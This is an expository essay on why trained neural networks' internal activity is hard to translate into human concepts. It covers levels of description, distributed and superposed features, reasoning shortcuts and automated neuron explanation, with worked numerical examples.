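# The Gap Between Neural-Network Activity and Concepts, and the Difficulty of Reading Concepts out of Trained Networks

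## Three levels of description: activity, concepts and symbols

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements that pass numbers to one another. These networks recognise faces, translate languages and drive today's chatbots. Engineers adjust a network on examples until its answers come out right, rather than writing rules for the task. They may then have a network that sorts its inputs very well but no account of what its internal numbers stand for.

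In his 1997 book chapter *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors treated this as a problem about levels of description. He wrote that even when we know that a network has learned to categorise its input correctly, "we may not be able to describe what the emerging network represents". Almost thirty years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) described the same problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

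### Units, weights and activation vectors

A network is made of units, each of which holds one number at a time, its activation. Every connection between two units has a weight, which sets the strength and sign of one unit's influence on the other. The influence is the sending unit's activation multiplied by the weight. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns any negative sum into zero, to get its own activation. Designers usually arrange units in layers. An input layer holds the numbers that describe the thing to classify, an output layer holds the answer, and one or more layers of hidden units lie between them.

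A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a network has to pick out ripe tomatoes from two measurements, redness and softness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It has a single hidden layer of three units, with these weights:

- unit 1 = 2 × redness − softness
- unit 2 = 2 × softness − redness
- unit 3 = redness + softness

Negative results become zero. The output is unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 + unit 3, and an output above 1 counts as "ripe". For a tomato with redness 0.9 and softness 0.6, unit 1 is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, unit 2 is 0.3 and unit 3 is 1.5, so the output is 2.1.

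| Tomato | Redness, softness | Hidden units | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 0.9, 0.6 | (1.2, 0.3, 1.5) | 2.1 | ripe |
| Also ripe | 0.8, 0.5 | (1.1, 0.2, 1.3) | 2.0 | ripe |
| Hard and green | 0.2, 0.0 | (0.4, 0.0, 0.2) | 0.6 | not ripe |
| Overripe | 0.9, 1.0 | (0.8, 1.1, 1.9) | 0.5 | not ripe |

The list of numbers in the third column is an activation vector, which gives the activity of a group of units at one moment. The three numbers are also coordinates, so each tomato is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per unit. This is the network's state space, which contains all possible activation vectors. Distances in it carry information. The two ripe tomatoes lie about 0.24 apart, while the overripe one is 0.98 from the first ripe one and the green one 1.56. A layer of four thousand units has a state space with four thousand axes, which nobody can picture,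 but distances are calculated the same way.

The network classifies all four tomatoes correctly, but it is harder to say what unit 2 stands for. The unit computes twice the softness minus the redness, cut off at zero, and English has no word for that. In the table it is high for the overripe tomato and low for the rest, but it is not a detector of overripeness, because a completely green and completely soft tomato would raise it to 2.0, well above its value for the overripe one. The inputs in this example at least have names, whereas the inputs to a network that classifies photographs are the brightness values of pixels, and a formula written in terms of pixels explains very little.

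A real network's weights start out random and are set by training rather than by hand. The training procedure feeds in an example, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If a ripe tomato came out at 0.8, too low, the procedure would raise each weight into the output unit in proportion to the activation it carries, adjust the earlier weights to reduce the same error, and go on to the next example. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky pointed out in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that because hidden units represent neither inputs nor outputs, no one specifies what their values should be. The puzzle arises because training checks only the category and leaves open how the network reaches it.

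### What each level captures and what it misses

Gärdenfors separated three ways of describing a system that handles information. A subconceptual description gives the activity of many units and the connections between them, as in the third column of the table. A conceptual description uses a few meaningful dimensions, such as hue or size, and the regions that concepts occupy in them. Ripe tomatoes, for example, would fill a region of a space with redness and softness as its axes. A symbolic description uses discrete names and rules for combining them, as in "this tomato is ripe" and "if a tomato is ripe, pick it".

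Most early work in artificial intelligence stayed on the symbolic level, which suits logical inference and the analysis of grammar because the form of an expression determines what can be done with it. A symbolic program starts with basic predicates, such as "ripe" or "green", which its programmer supplies. It can combine them endlessly, but the method does not explain how a system could acquire a new basic predicate or how the meaning of an old one changes with experience. Gärdenfors argued that much of the work of learning from experience is already over by the time the predicates are in place.

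Gärdenfors used a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Logic alone gives no reason to expect the next one to be green rather than grue, because it treats all predicates alike. People easily choose green, and Gärdenfors argued that they do so by relying on a sense of similarity that the symbolic level does not contain. He also raised a related problem from Stevan Harnad, called the symbol grounding problem. If a program defines its symbols only through other symbols, their meaning depends on the people who read them.

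Networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They learn categories from examples, adapt them to new ones, and tolerate noise that would disrupt a rule-based program. They also represent similarity, as the distances between tomatoes showed, but Gärdenfors thought they learned similarities only after a great deal of training. The categories they learn stay implicit in weights and activity, and the information at this level is too rich and too little organised to use in reasoning or speech. Methods such as Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising maps can reduce it to fewer dimensions, but Gärdenfors conceded that there is "no general recipe" for working out what those dimensions mean.

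Gärdenfors proposes the conceptual level as a bridge between activity and symbols. At this level, an object is a point in a space whose axes are qualities, a concept is a region of that space, and similarity is distance. Symbols get their meaning by referring to regions, which explains where predicates come from, and a region can move or grow with experience. The proposal does not include a method for finding such a space inside a network that has already been trained. Gärdenfors offered the theory chiefly as a tool for building artificial systems, whose builders can choose the axes in advance.

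People use the word "vector" on both levels, which hides this difficulty, as he warned. An activation vector, such as (1.2, 0.3, 1.5) for the first tomato, has one entry for each unit in the network and carries noise and redundancy from the input. A conceptual vector, such as (0.9, 0.6) for the same tomato, has few entries, each with a meaning, and the distances between such vectors are simple. This toy example is easier than the real problem because it starts with the meaningful pair. An investigator studying a trained network has only the activations, usually thousands of them.

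Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, described the levels as differing in "scales of resolution", not as rival theories. In the earlier chapter, he stated that the same system can be a network, a conceptual space and a manipulator of symbols, depending on the perspective.

### Smolensky's subsymbolic level

Smolensky had already used the term "subconceptual" in his 1988 paper, where he took a less conciliatory view. He argued against the assumption that skilled, intuitive behaviour (seeing, speaking one's native language, an expert's quick judgement) consists of following unconscious rules stated in word-like symbols, and proposed what he called the subsymbolic hypothesis instead.

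The state of a neural network is a vector of numbers, one per unit. An equation governs how the vector changes, and the network's knowledge lies in its weights. Smolensky argued that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. This kind of code is usually called a distributed representation. He rejected the simpler idea that each unit stands for something like a word, because such a network would have too little computing power. A symbolic program can use simple meanings because it can perform operations of any complexity on them. A network's operations are little more than weighted sums, so the complexity has to be in the meanings. A web of word-units exciting one another could not answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

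His illustration was a network by David Rumelhart and James McClelland that turned English verbs into their past tense. It represents the verb "go" as a large pattern over fine-grained properties of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". No speaker thinks of "go" in those terms, but a phonologist could, because the designers took the properties from linguistic theory. Hidden units have no predefined descriptions of this kind.

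The last step of the hypothesis is that the equations hold exactly for single units and their connections, while patterns have no equations of their own. Anyone who wants to know how one pattern affects another must work it out from the units, and can generally do so only approximately. A description in terms of concepts will therefore be incomplete, informal or imprecise. Smolensky compared this description to classical mechanics, which works well enough in many situations, and the description in terms of units to quantum mechanics, which explains why classical mechanics works and when it fails.

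The awkward result of this view is that exact laws hold only for things with no meaning that a person would recognise. However, Smolensky said plainly that he was formulating a position and not defending its scientific merit, and he expected a serious empirical test to be at least a decade off. His argument about computing power counts against a network in which every unit stands for a word, but it does not rule out that some units in a trained network have a meaning one can name.

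Smolensky's "conceptual level" corresponds to Gärdenfors's symbolic level, because it is the level of consciously used, word-like concepts on which symbolic programs operate. In 1988 Smolensky went from activity to words in a single step, whereas Gärdenfors put a geometric level between them, which he called conceptual. Smolensky held that the complete formal account of intuition is at the level of the units, and that a symbolic theory claiming to be exact and complete is incompatible with his own. Gärdenfors saw no conflict between the levels. He thought the conceptual level leaves out detail because the detail is irrelevant, and that a creature that kept all of it would not be forming concepts. If a verbal description of a network makes slightly wrong predictions, Smolensky would expect that of any such description, whereas a follower of Gärdenfors has reason to look for better dimensions.

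In *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, Smolensky (2012) later added a middle level too, the vectorial, between the symbolic and neural levels. He also gave a mathematical construction, based on tensor products, that maps symbol structures to vectors. The vectorial level treats a pattern of activity as a point in an abstract space, and the neural level adds an axis for each neuron. The vectorial level only partly resembles Gärdenfors's middle level, because its space need not have few dimensions and no single dimension has to mean something.

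### Transformers and the residual stream

The networks in these debates were small by present standards. Current language models are mostly transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns an activation vector to each position in the text. The vector then passes through many layers of two alternating types. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, and ordinary layers of units work on one position at a time. Each layer computes something from the vector x and adds the result to it, so that x becomes x + f(x). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centers its analysis on this running sum, called the residual stream, and treats it as a channel that carries information from earlier layers to later ones. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in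 small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *Talking Heads* found that, in two language models, layers add information to small subspaces of the stream and later layers retrieve it from there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

### Concepts and features

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish the concepts people have from the features a network encodes. A concept is a category or quality that a person can grasp and usually name, like ripeness. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, whether or not people have a word for it. "Twice the softness minus the redness" is a feature of the tomato network. Some features match concepts, but researchers have to investigate whether a given one does.

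Researchers do not use "feature" consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current meanings: a single neuron, a direction in state space, one of the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions), and a component of a circuit, meaning a part of the network that contributes to some behaviour. The paper attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. None of the four meanings requires people to have a word for the feature. This is right, because a definition limited to what people can interpret would rule out in advance any features that people lack concepts for.

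*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected people's descriptions of features in vision models and scored each one for the describer's confidence and for accuracy. People named some features confidently and accurately, and others with neither confidence nor accuracy. They also named some confidently but wrongly, so a label can't be trusted just because it feels right. In language models, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) looked for features whose activity followed human ratings of what words mean, such as how far a meaning involves the senses. Most of the features with the highest correlations had no obvious meaning. Amplifying either of two features, one linked to sensory properties and the other to internal ones, made the model list many more properties of the matching type, so a feature can have a measurable effect on behaviour before anyone has a satisfactory name for it.

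*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) argues that a feature should be named after a human concept only if it both activates on the right examples and plays that concept's role in the network's computation. The paper takes up a suggestion by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben that networks learn human and non-human concepts side by side. It concludes that whether people could ever understand the non-human ones is an open question.

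## Why the axes of a network's state space need not be concepts

Unit 2 of the tomato network computes a quantity that English has no word for, but the network may still represent redness and softness. The unit axes are only one way of measuring positions in a state space. A familiar property can lie along a direction between the axes, where anyone who inspects one unit at a time will miss it.

### Patterns spread over many units

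The simplest code gives each thing its own unit, so that one unit means "chimpanzee" and another "gorilla". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation and argued for distributed ones, in which different things share units. Ten on-off units can label only ten things in a local code, but up to 1,024 if each thing is labelled by a pattern across all ten units.

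Distributed codes were also attractive because they generalise. People who learn that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too, and Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a distributed code produces this effect without extra machinery. Suppose every ape's pattern consists of two units that all apes share and one unit of its own. These units feed an output unit for "likes onions", and all the weights start at zero. Training on chimpanzees raises the three active weights equally, to 1/3 each, so the output for a chimpanzee is 1. The gorilla pattern uses two of those weights, so its output is already 2/3 without any training on gorillas. If training then adds gibbons and orangutans, which dislike onions, the shared weights settle at about 0.14 and the chimpanzee's own weight at 0.71. The output for gorillas drops to 0.29 because a high output now depends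 mainly on the chimpanzee's own unit, which is sensible given that the other two apes in the training dislike onions.

This makes the network harder to read, because no single weight now stores the fact about chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues conceded that a unit reserved for one concept acts as a "handle", since it is easier to name and the theorist who built the network knows what it stands for.

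### Concepts as directions

A pattern over many units is also a direction in state space. Take a layer with just two units, and suppose that training has given them these weights:

- unit a = redness + softness
- unit b = redness − softness

The tomato with redness 0.9 and softness 0.6 produces the activation vector (1.5, 0.3). Neither unit alone measures redness or softness. Redness is the average of the two activations, (1.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.9, and softness is half their difference, (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. The vector is therefore 0.9 × (1, 1) + 0.6 × (1, −1). Redness lies along the direction (1, 1), in which both units rise together, and softness lies along (1, −1), in which one rises as the other falls.

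The linear representation hypothesis generalises this picture to trained networks. In the version that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give, each concept has its own vector and the network's activation vector is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, let each feature have a strength as well, so that the activation vector is

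x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present.

The hypothesis concerns only the form in which a network stores features, not how it computes them. Working out from pixels whether a photograph contains a dog's snout takes many nonlinear steps, even if the network stores the result linearly. Elhage and colleagues argued that linear features are easy for the next layer to use. Each unit there computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if its weights point along that feature's direction. Extracting a feature stored in another form would usually take several layers. They also cited the finding that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". These are good reasons to expect many features to be linear, but they do not establish that all of them are.

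### Smolensky's two sets of coordinates

Two years before his paper on the subsymbolic level, Smolensky analysed the relation between units and patterns in a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a two-volume collection on neural-network models of the mind. He treated the units and the patterns as two coordinate systems for the same space. A state's neural coordinates are the activities of its units, and its conceptual coordinates are the amounts of each meaningful pattern it contains. The ripe tomato has neural coordinates (1.5, 0.3) and conceptual coordinates (0.9, 0.6).

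Let P be the matrix that converts neural coordinates x into conceptual coordinates y, so that y = Px. Its inverse, P⁻¹, converts them back. Suppose the network's next step is linear and multiplies x by a weight matrix W. The new state is Wx, and its conceptual coordinates are PWx. Since x = P⁻¹y, this equals PWP⁻¹y. The matrix PWP⁻¹ therefore describes the same step in conceptual coordinates that W describes in neural coordinates.

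Suppose that in the tomato layer, W gives each unit three quarters of its own activity plus one quarter of the other's. The activation vector (1.5, 0.3) then becomes (1.2, 0.6). The purpose of this step is hard to see from the weights. The same step becomes clear in conceptual coordinates, where (0.9, 0.6) becomes (0.9, 0.3), because PWP⁻¹ leaves redness unchanged and halves softness.

Michael Jordan's chapter in the same book derives this rule and concludes that, in general, the behaviour of a linear model depends on how its input vectors combine, not on the axes used to describe them. Nobody could tell from the inputs and outputs of such a network whether its "real" elements were the units or the patterns.

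*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network whose individual hidden units do not correspond to the two arguments of the function it computes. Rotating the axes puts each argument in its own dimension. An investigator who used only the original axes would therefore wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the arguments separately.

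### What a nonlinearity changes

Applying a nonlinear function to each unit separately breaks this equivalence. A common function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the cut-off at zero used in the first tomato network.

Consider a tomato that is completely green and completely soft, with redness 0 and softness 1. Before the nonlinearity its activation vector is x = (1, −1). The conceptual axes lie at 45 degrees to the unit axes, and the order of the two operations now matters:

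- ReLU on the units first gives (1, 0). Converting to conceptual coordinates then gives redness 0.5 and softness 0.5.
- Converting first gives redness 0 and softness 1. ReLU on those coordinates leaves them unchanged.

The network follows the first order, because its ReLU acts on units. A tomato with no redness at all comes out half red.

A theorist can still write the step in conceptual coordinates, as P ReLU(P⁻¹y), but this formula converts the concepts to unit activities, applies the cut-off to those, and converts the result back. The new redness depends on the old softness as well as the old redness, through a condition on units that have no name. This gives a concrete basis for Smolensky's later view that only units obey simple exact laws, but it also limits that view, because an exact equation for the concepts exists whenever P has an inverse, though it is less simple than the equation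 for units. For the ripe tomato, both units are positive, so ReLU has no effect and the linear equivalence holds exactly. Jordan similarly argued that one can treat a system whose units have a linear range as linear as long as the inputs stay within that range.

In an ordinary layer, the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so the unit axes are not interchangeable with other axes. Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis, meaning axes that the network's design makes special. In such a layer, there is some pressure during training to align features with units. A transformer's residual stream has no such function acting on its separate entries. Rotating the whole stream, and adjusting the weights that write to it and read from it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is little reason to expect the 500th entry of the stream to mean anything, while it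 is at least reasonable to ask what the 500th unit of an ordinary layer responds to.

### More features than units

So far there have been as many directions as concepts, and the right change of axes separates the concepts completely. In superposition, a network stores more features than its state space has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, so no change of axes can separate all the features completely.

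A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) and then applying ReLU. Each of these directions has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two.

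Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The activation vector is d₁, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into readings of 1, 0 and 0. These match the features exactly, even though three features share two dimensions. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the activation vector is d₁ + d₂. Features 1 and 2 each get a reading of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the dot product for feature 3 is −1, which ReLU sets to 0. The network recovers the right two features, but at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel and every reading is 0.

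Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If three features are each active one time in twenty, independently of one another, two or more are active in only about 5 per cent of the cases where any is active. If each is active half the time, this rises to 57 per cent. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Most features of text are sparse, since few sentences mention any particular person or chemical.

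The two axes of this plane also don't work as labels for the features. The first unit has activity 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for features 2 and 3. Rotating the axes can align one of them with a feature, but no rotation gives each of the three features its own axis.

In a high-dimensional space, letting directions overlap slightly makes room for many more of them. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of many small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size in n dimensions is 1/√n, or about 0.016 when n is 4,000. At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of directions whose overlaps all stay below a small value ε grows exponentially with n. There are at least e^(nε²/4) of them, by a standard probability argument. With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 22,000 directions in 4,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 8,000.

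Small overlaps between feature directions add up when many features are active at once. If k features in random directions of an n-dimensional space are each active at strength 1, the typical disturbance to the reading of any one feature is about √(k/n). In 4,000 dimensions, this is 0.16 for 100 active features, which a network can tolerate or filter out, but with 4,000 active features it reaches 1, the strength of an active feature. A network may therefore be able to store far more features than it can use at once.

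### The toy-model experiments

The argument so far shows that superposition is possible, not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with networks small enough to understand completely. They generated artificial inputs with n features. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze these n numbers into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

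h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the network's direction for feature i. Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, reads each feature back by a dot product, as in the triangle, and b holds an adjustable constant for each feature. Training reduced the squared reconstruction error, with larger penalties for features that the experimenters had marked as important.

A version without the ReLU always kept the m most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were usually active, but began to store more as they became sparser. With five features in two dimensions, it gave the two most important features an axis each at low sparsity. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as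 a pentagon.

The difference comes from how much interference harms the reconstruction. In a linear network, every overlap between two directions disturbs the reconstruction, and Elhage and colleagues showed that this disturbance always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. With a ReLU, a negative overlap does no harm when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. A small positive overlap can also be harmless if b is slightly negative.

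The smallest case of this trade-off has two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and output the average value of the other, or it can store them as opposites, one as positive numbers and one as negative. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose both features are equally important. The average squared error of the first solution is p/3 − p²/4. The second has an error only when both features are active, and its average squared error is p²/3. The second solution is better when p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.1 its error is about one ninth as large. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in this case, the trained networks jumped abruptly from one solution to another, much as their formulas predicted. They compared the jumps to phase changes such as the freezing of water.

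With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed regular shapes. To measure each feature's share of a dimension, the researchers projected every feature, itself included, onto that feature's direction, added up the squares of these projections, and divided the feature's squared length by the total. In the triangle above, this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. An opposite pair gives 1/2 per feature and a pentagon gives 2/5. The measured shares clustered at such fractions. The researchers suspected that such neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model, whose features were all alike and independent.

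"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested features that tend to occur together or apart. Networks placed features that occur together at right angles where there was room, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. When space was very short, networks merged two features that occur together into one direction representing their sum. Features that rarely occur together interfere least when stored in overlapping directions. A unit may therefore be hard to name because it responds to things that are unrelated in meaning but seldom appear in the same input.

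In a last experiment, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can calculate with features in this state by training networks with 40 hidden units to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. When the inputs were dense, each unit responded to a single feature. As the inputs became sparser, some and eventually all of the units became polysemantic, responding to several apparently unrelated features. At intermediate sparsity, many units responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to several others. Someone who looked only at the strongest responses would have thought these units simpler than they were.

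### Evidence from language models

The experimenters knew the features in these networks because they had invented them. No list of features exists for a language model, so nobody can count them and compare the total with the number of dimensions. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for indirect evidence. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a labelled property from activity, and limited each probe to a few neurons. They tested over 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

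In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that each fired on many unrelated word sequences. A compound such as "social security" was represented by a combination of several such neurons. Each of these neurons also responds to other phrases, but if those phrases differ from neuron to neuron, only the shared phrase activates them all. In toy models, superposition was associated with large input weights and negative biases, and this pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the language models' layers than in the rest. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to specialise in a single broad property, such as whether the text is Python code, but Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that they could not conclusively show that a neuron responds to only one thing.

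More recent work supports the idea that the nonlinearity makes unit axes special. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that controls whether Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. They compared neuron activity immediately after the nonlinearity with the same layer's outputs, which are weighted sums of that activity. The set was about 100 times smaller when it was made of neurons, and they suggest that the privileged basis is the reason. The comparison involves more than a change of axes, since a transformer layer has more neurons than outputs, but a hundredfold difference is hard to reconcile with the view that unit axes are arbitrary everywhere. With a better method of scoring neurons, around 200 of them reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, so superposition does not rule out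 useful work with single neurons.

### Features that are not straight lines

Arbitrary axes, crowded directions and curved features are separate possibilities, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The two-unit tomato layer has unhelpful axes but no superposition, since it stores two features in two dimensions. Rotating its axes by 45 degrees makes both features readable. Rotation does not help with the triangle, where an investigator needs a list of more directions than there are units. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such a list. Both examples assume that each feature is a straight direction, along which a larger value means more of the feature.

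Some properties do not fit that form. Imagine a network that encodes the hour as a point on a circle, with twelve o'clock at (0, 1), three at (1, 0), six at (0, −1) and nine at (−1, 0). No direction can mean "later", because the hours repeat. A probe that read only the vertical coordinate would give three o'clock and nine o'clock the same value, zero. Recovering the hour requires both coordinates and some knowledge of the circle. Other features lie along open curves, such as one language model's count of the characters in a line of text.

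Elhage and colleagues had the intuition that nonlinear codes would generally be inefficient for a network. They also observed that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. The clock's code is linear if the features are "horizontal position" and "vertical position", but curved if the feature is the hour. The linear description is accurate, but it also allows states such as (0, 0) and (2, 2), which correspond to no hour.

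## Why learned categories are hard to describe

After finding a direction or curve along which a network's activity varies in an orderly way, an investigator still has to put into words what it stands for. The evidence is what the network does and which inputs make the unit or direction active, and both leave more room for error than one might expect.

### One behaviour, several meanings

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a self-driving car. A neural network sets two symbols, "pedestrian" and "red light", to 0 or 1 based on a dashcam image. Under a fixed rule, the car stops if either symbol is 1 and goes otherwise. Training checks only this decision, so it could produce at least three different networks. Each pair of numbers below gives "pedestrian" first and "red light" second.

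| Scene | Network A | Network B | Network C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | go |
| Pedestrian only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | stop |
| Red light only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | stop |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | stop |

All three networks make the right decision every time. In B, the two symbols have swapped meanings. In C, "red light" comes on for anything that should stop the car, and "pedestrian" never comes on. The table covers every combination of pedestrians and red lights, so more driving data would not distinguish the three networks.

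There are many more such networks. A network has to assign (0, 0) to an empty road, because only that setting leads to "go", but it can assign any of the other three settings to each of the other three scenes. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that fit the data, and only one is the intended one. So many fit because "or" gives the same output for three settings that the symbols are supposed to distinguish. Marconato and colleagues contrast this rule with a task whose output is twice the first symbol plus the second. Its four cases have four different outputs, so only one assignment fits.

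The survey uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for a system that reaches correct answers through wrongly assigned symbols. The error does no harm until someone relies on the symbols. When B stops for a pedestrian, it reports a red light as the reason. If engineers reuse B in an ambulance and add a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it will then drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. Marconato and colleagues found many reports of shortcuts in standard test tasks, but they concede that it is hard to tell how common shortcuts are in real applications.

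This is Harnad's symbol grounding problem again. The symbols now depend on images as well as other symbols, but the people who wrote the rule still choose their names.

### What removes the ambiguity

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the decisions. A single image labelled "pedestrian, no red light" rules out both B and C. But it does not guarantee A, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get others wrong. In the worst case, someone has to label every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added concept. In the experiments the survey compares, concept labels prevented shortcuts in arithmetic and simple visual-logic tasks but not in a driving dataset.

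A second task that uses the same symbols also helps. Suppose the network also has to learn the ambulance rule, so that in an emergency it stops only for pedestrians. B and C now both make mistakes. If the symbols do not depend on whether there is an emergency, only 4 of the 27 assignments still work. In all four, "pedestrian" is correct, but "red light" may be on or off whenever a pedestrian is present.

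Engineers can also add a rule, for example that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the training data include pedestrians at green lights, and the network detects green lights correctly, B would violate this rule by reporting both colours. Engineers can't always add such a rule. When a network learns digits from their sums, for example, the rules are those of arithmetic, and engineers can't add a constraint to them.

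Some researchers try to correct the names after training by comparing each symbol with labelled images. This works for B, where swapping the two names is enough. It cannot work for C, because one symbol covers both pedestrians and red lights, and renaming it cannot separate them.

Most networks have neither named symbols nor a written rule, so the investigator has to supply both. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of translation. A person can run the network and translate its output into human terms, or translate the input into human terms and work out the answer by ordinary reasoning. The network is interpretable to that person, under that translation, if both routes always give the same result. Agreement on the inputs tested does not establish agreement on the rest, and even a picture of only 100 black-or-white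 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Several translations may also pass the same checks, as the driving networks did.

### Fitting the planets without orbits

A network may also predict well without any variable for the concept a person would use. For example, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a network on a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, mostly made on dates when Mars was opposite the Sun. The network took as input the number of days since the first observation and output the two angles that locate Mars in the sky.

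The network learned two curves, one for each angle, from about twenty observations. According to Freeborn, they matched the recorded positions and captured real regularities, including the synodic period, which is the time Earth and Mars take to return to the same alignment with the Sun, and the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards. But the network gave no value for the orbit's size or eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle. Someone would have to add a model of orbits in space to get these.

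Freeborn's second version has such a model built in. Its adjustable quantities are the properties of an elliptical orbit, and fixed geometry converts them into angles in the sky. It arrived at an eccentricity of about 0.096 and a period of about 687 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn acknowledges that this version starts with much of Kepler's insight. The orbital elements appeared because the designer had included them as adjustable quantities, not because predicting angles required them.

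A network can contain a trace of a property even if no variable stands for it. Freeborn also trained a network to reproduce a mathematical function of position in space that is zero on the surface of a doughnut. The surface on which the trained network's output was zero had exactly one hole, although the training data contained no explicit description of holes. The hole was a property of the whole learned function, and Freeborn had to extract the surface and do a calculation to find it.

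### Describe, predict, score

Since behaviour is a poor guide to meaning, most investigators start from the inputs that excite a unit. In 2023, a team at OpenAI automated this work with language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the steps:

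1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and keep the 20 that excite a given neuron most.
2. Show these to a stronger model, GPT-4, together with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give another copy of the stronger model only the description and some text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

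The usual score is the correlation between the two. If aᵢ is the real activation at token i, cᵢ is the predicted one and n is the number of tokens, then

s = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

where μ is the average of each set of numbers and σ its standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, 0 means that there is no linear relation, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to go the wrong way. Most of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored low. That may be the fault of the neurons as much as the method, since a polysemantic neuron may have no short description.

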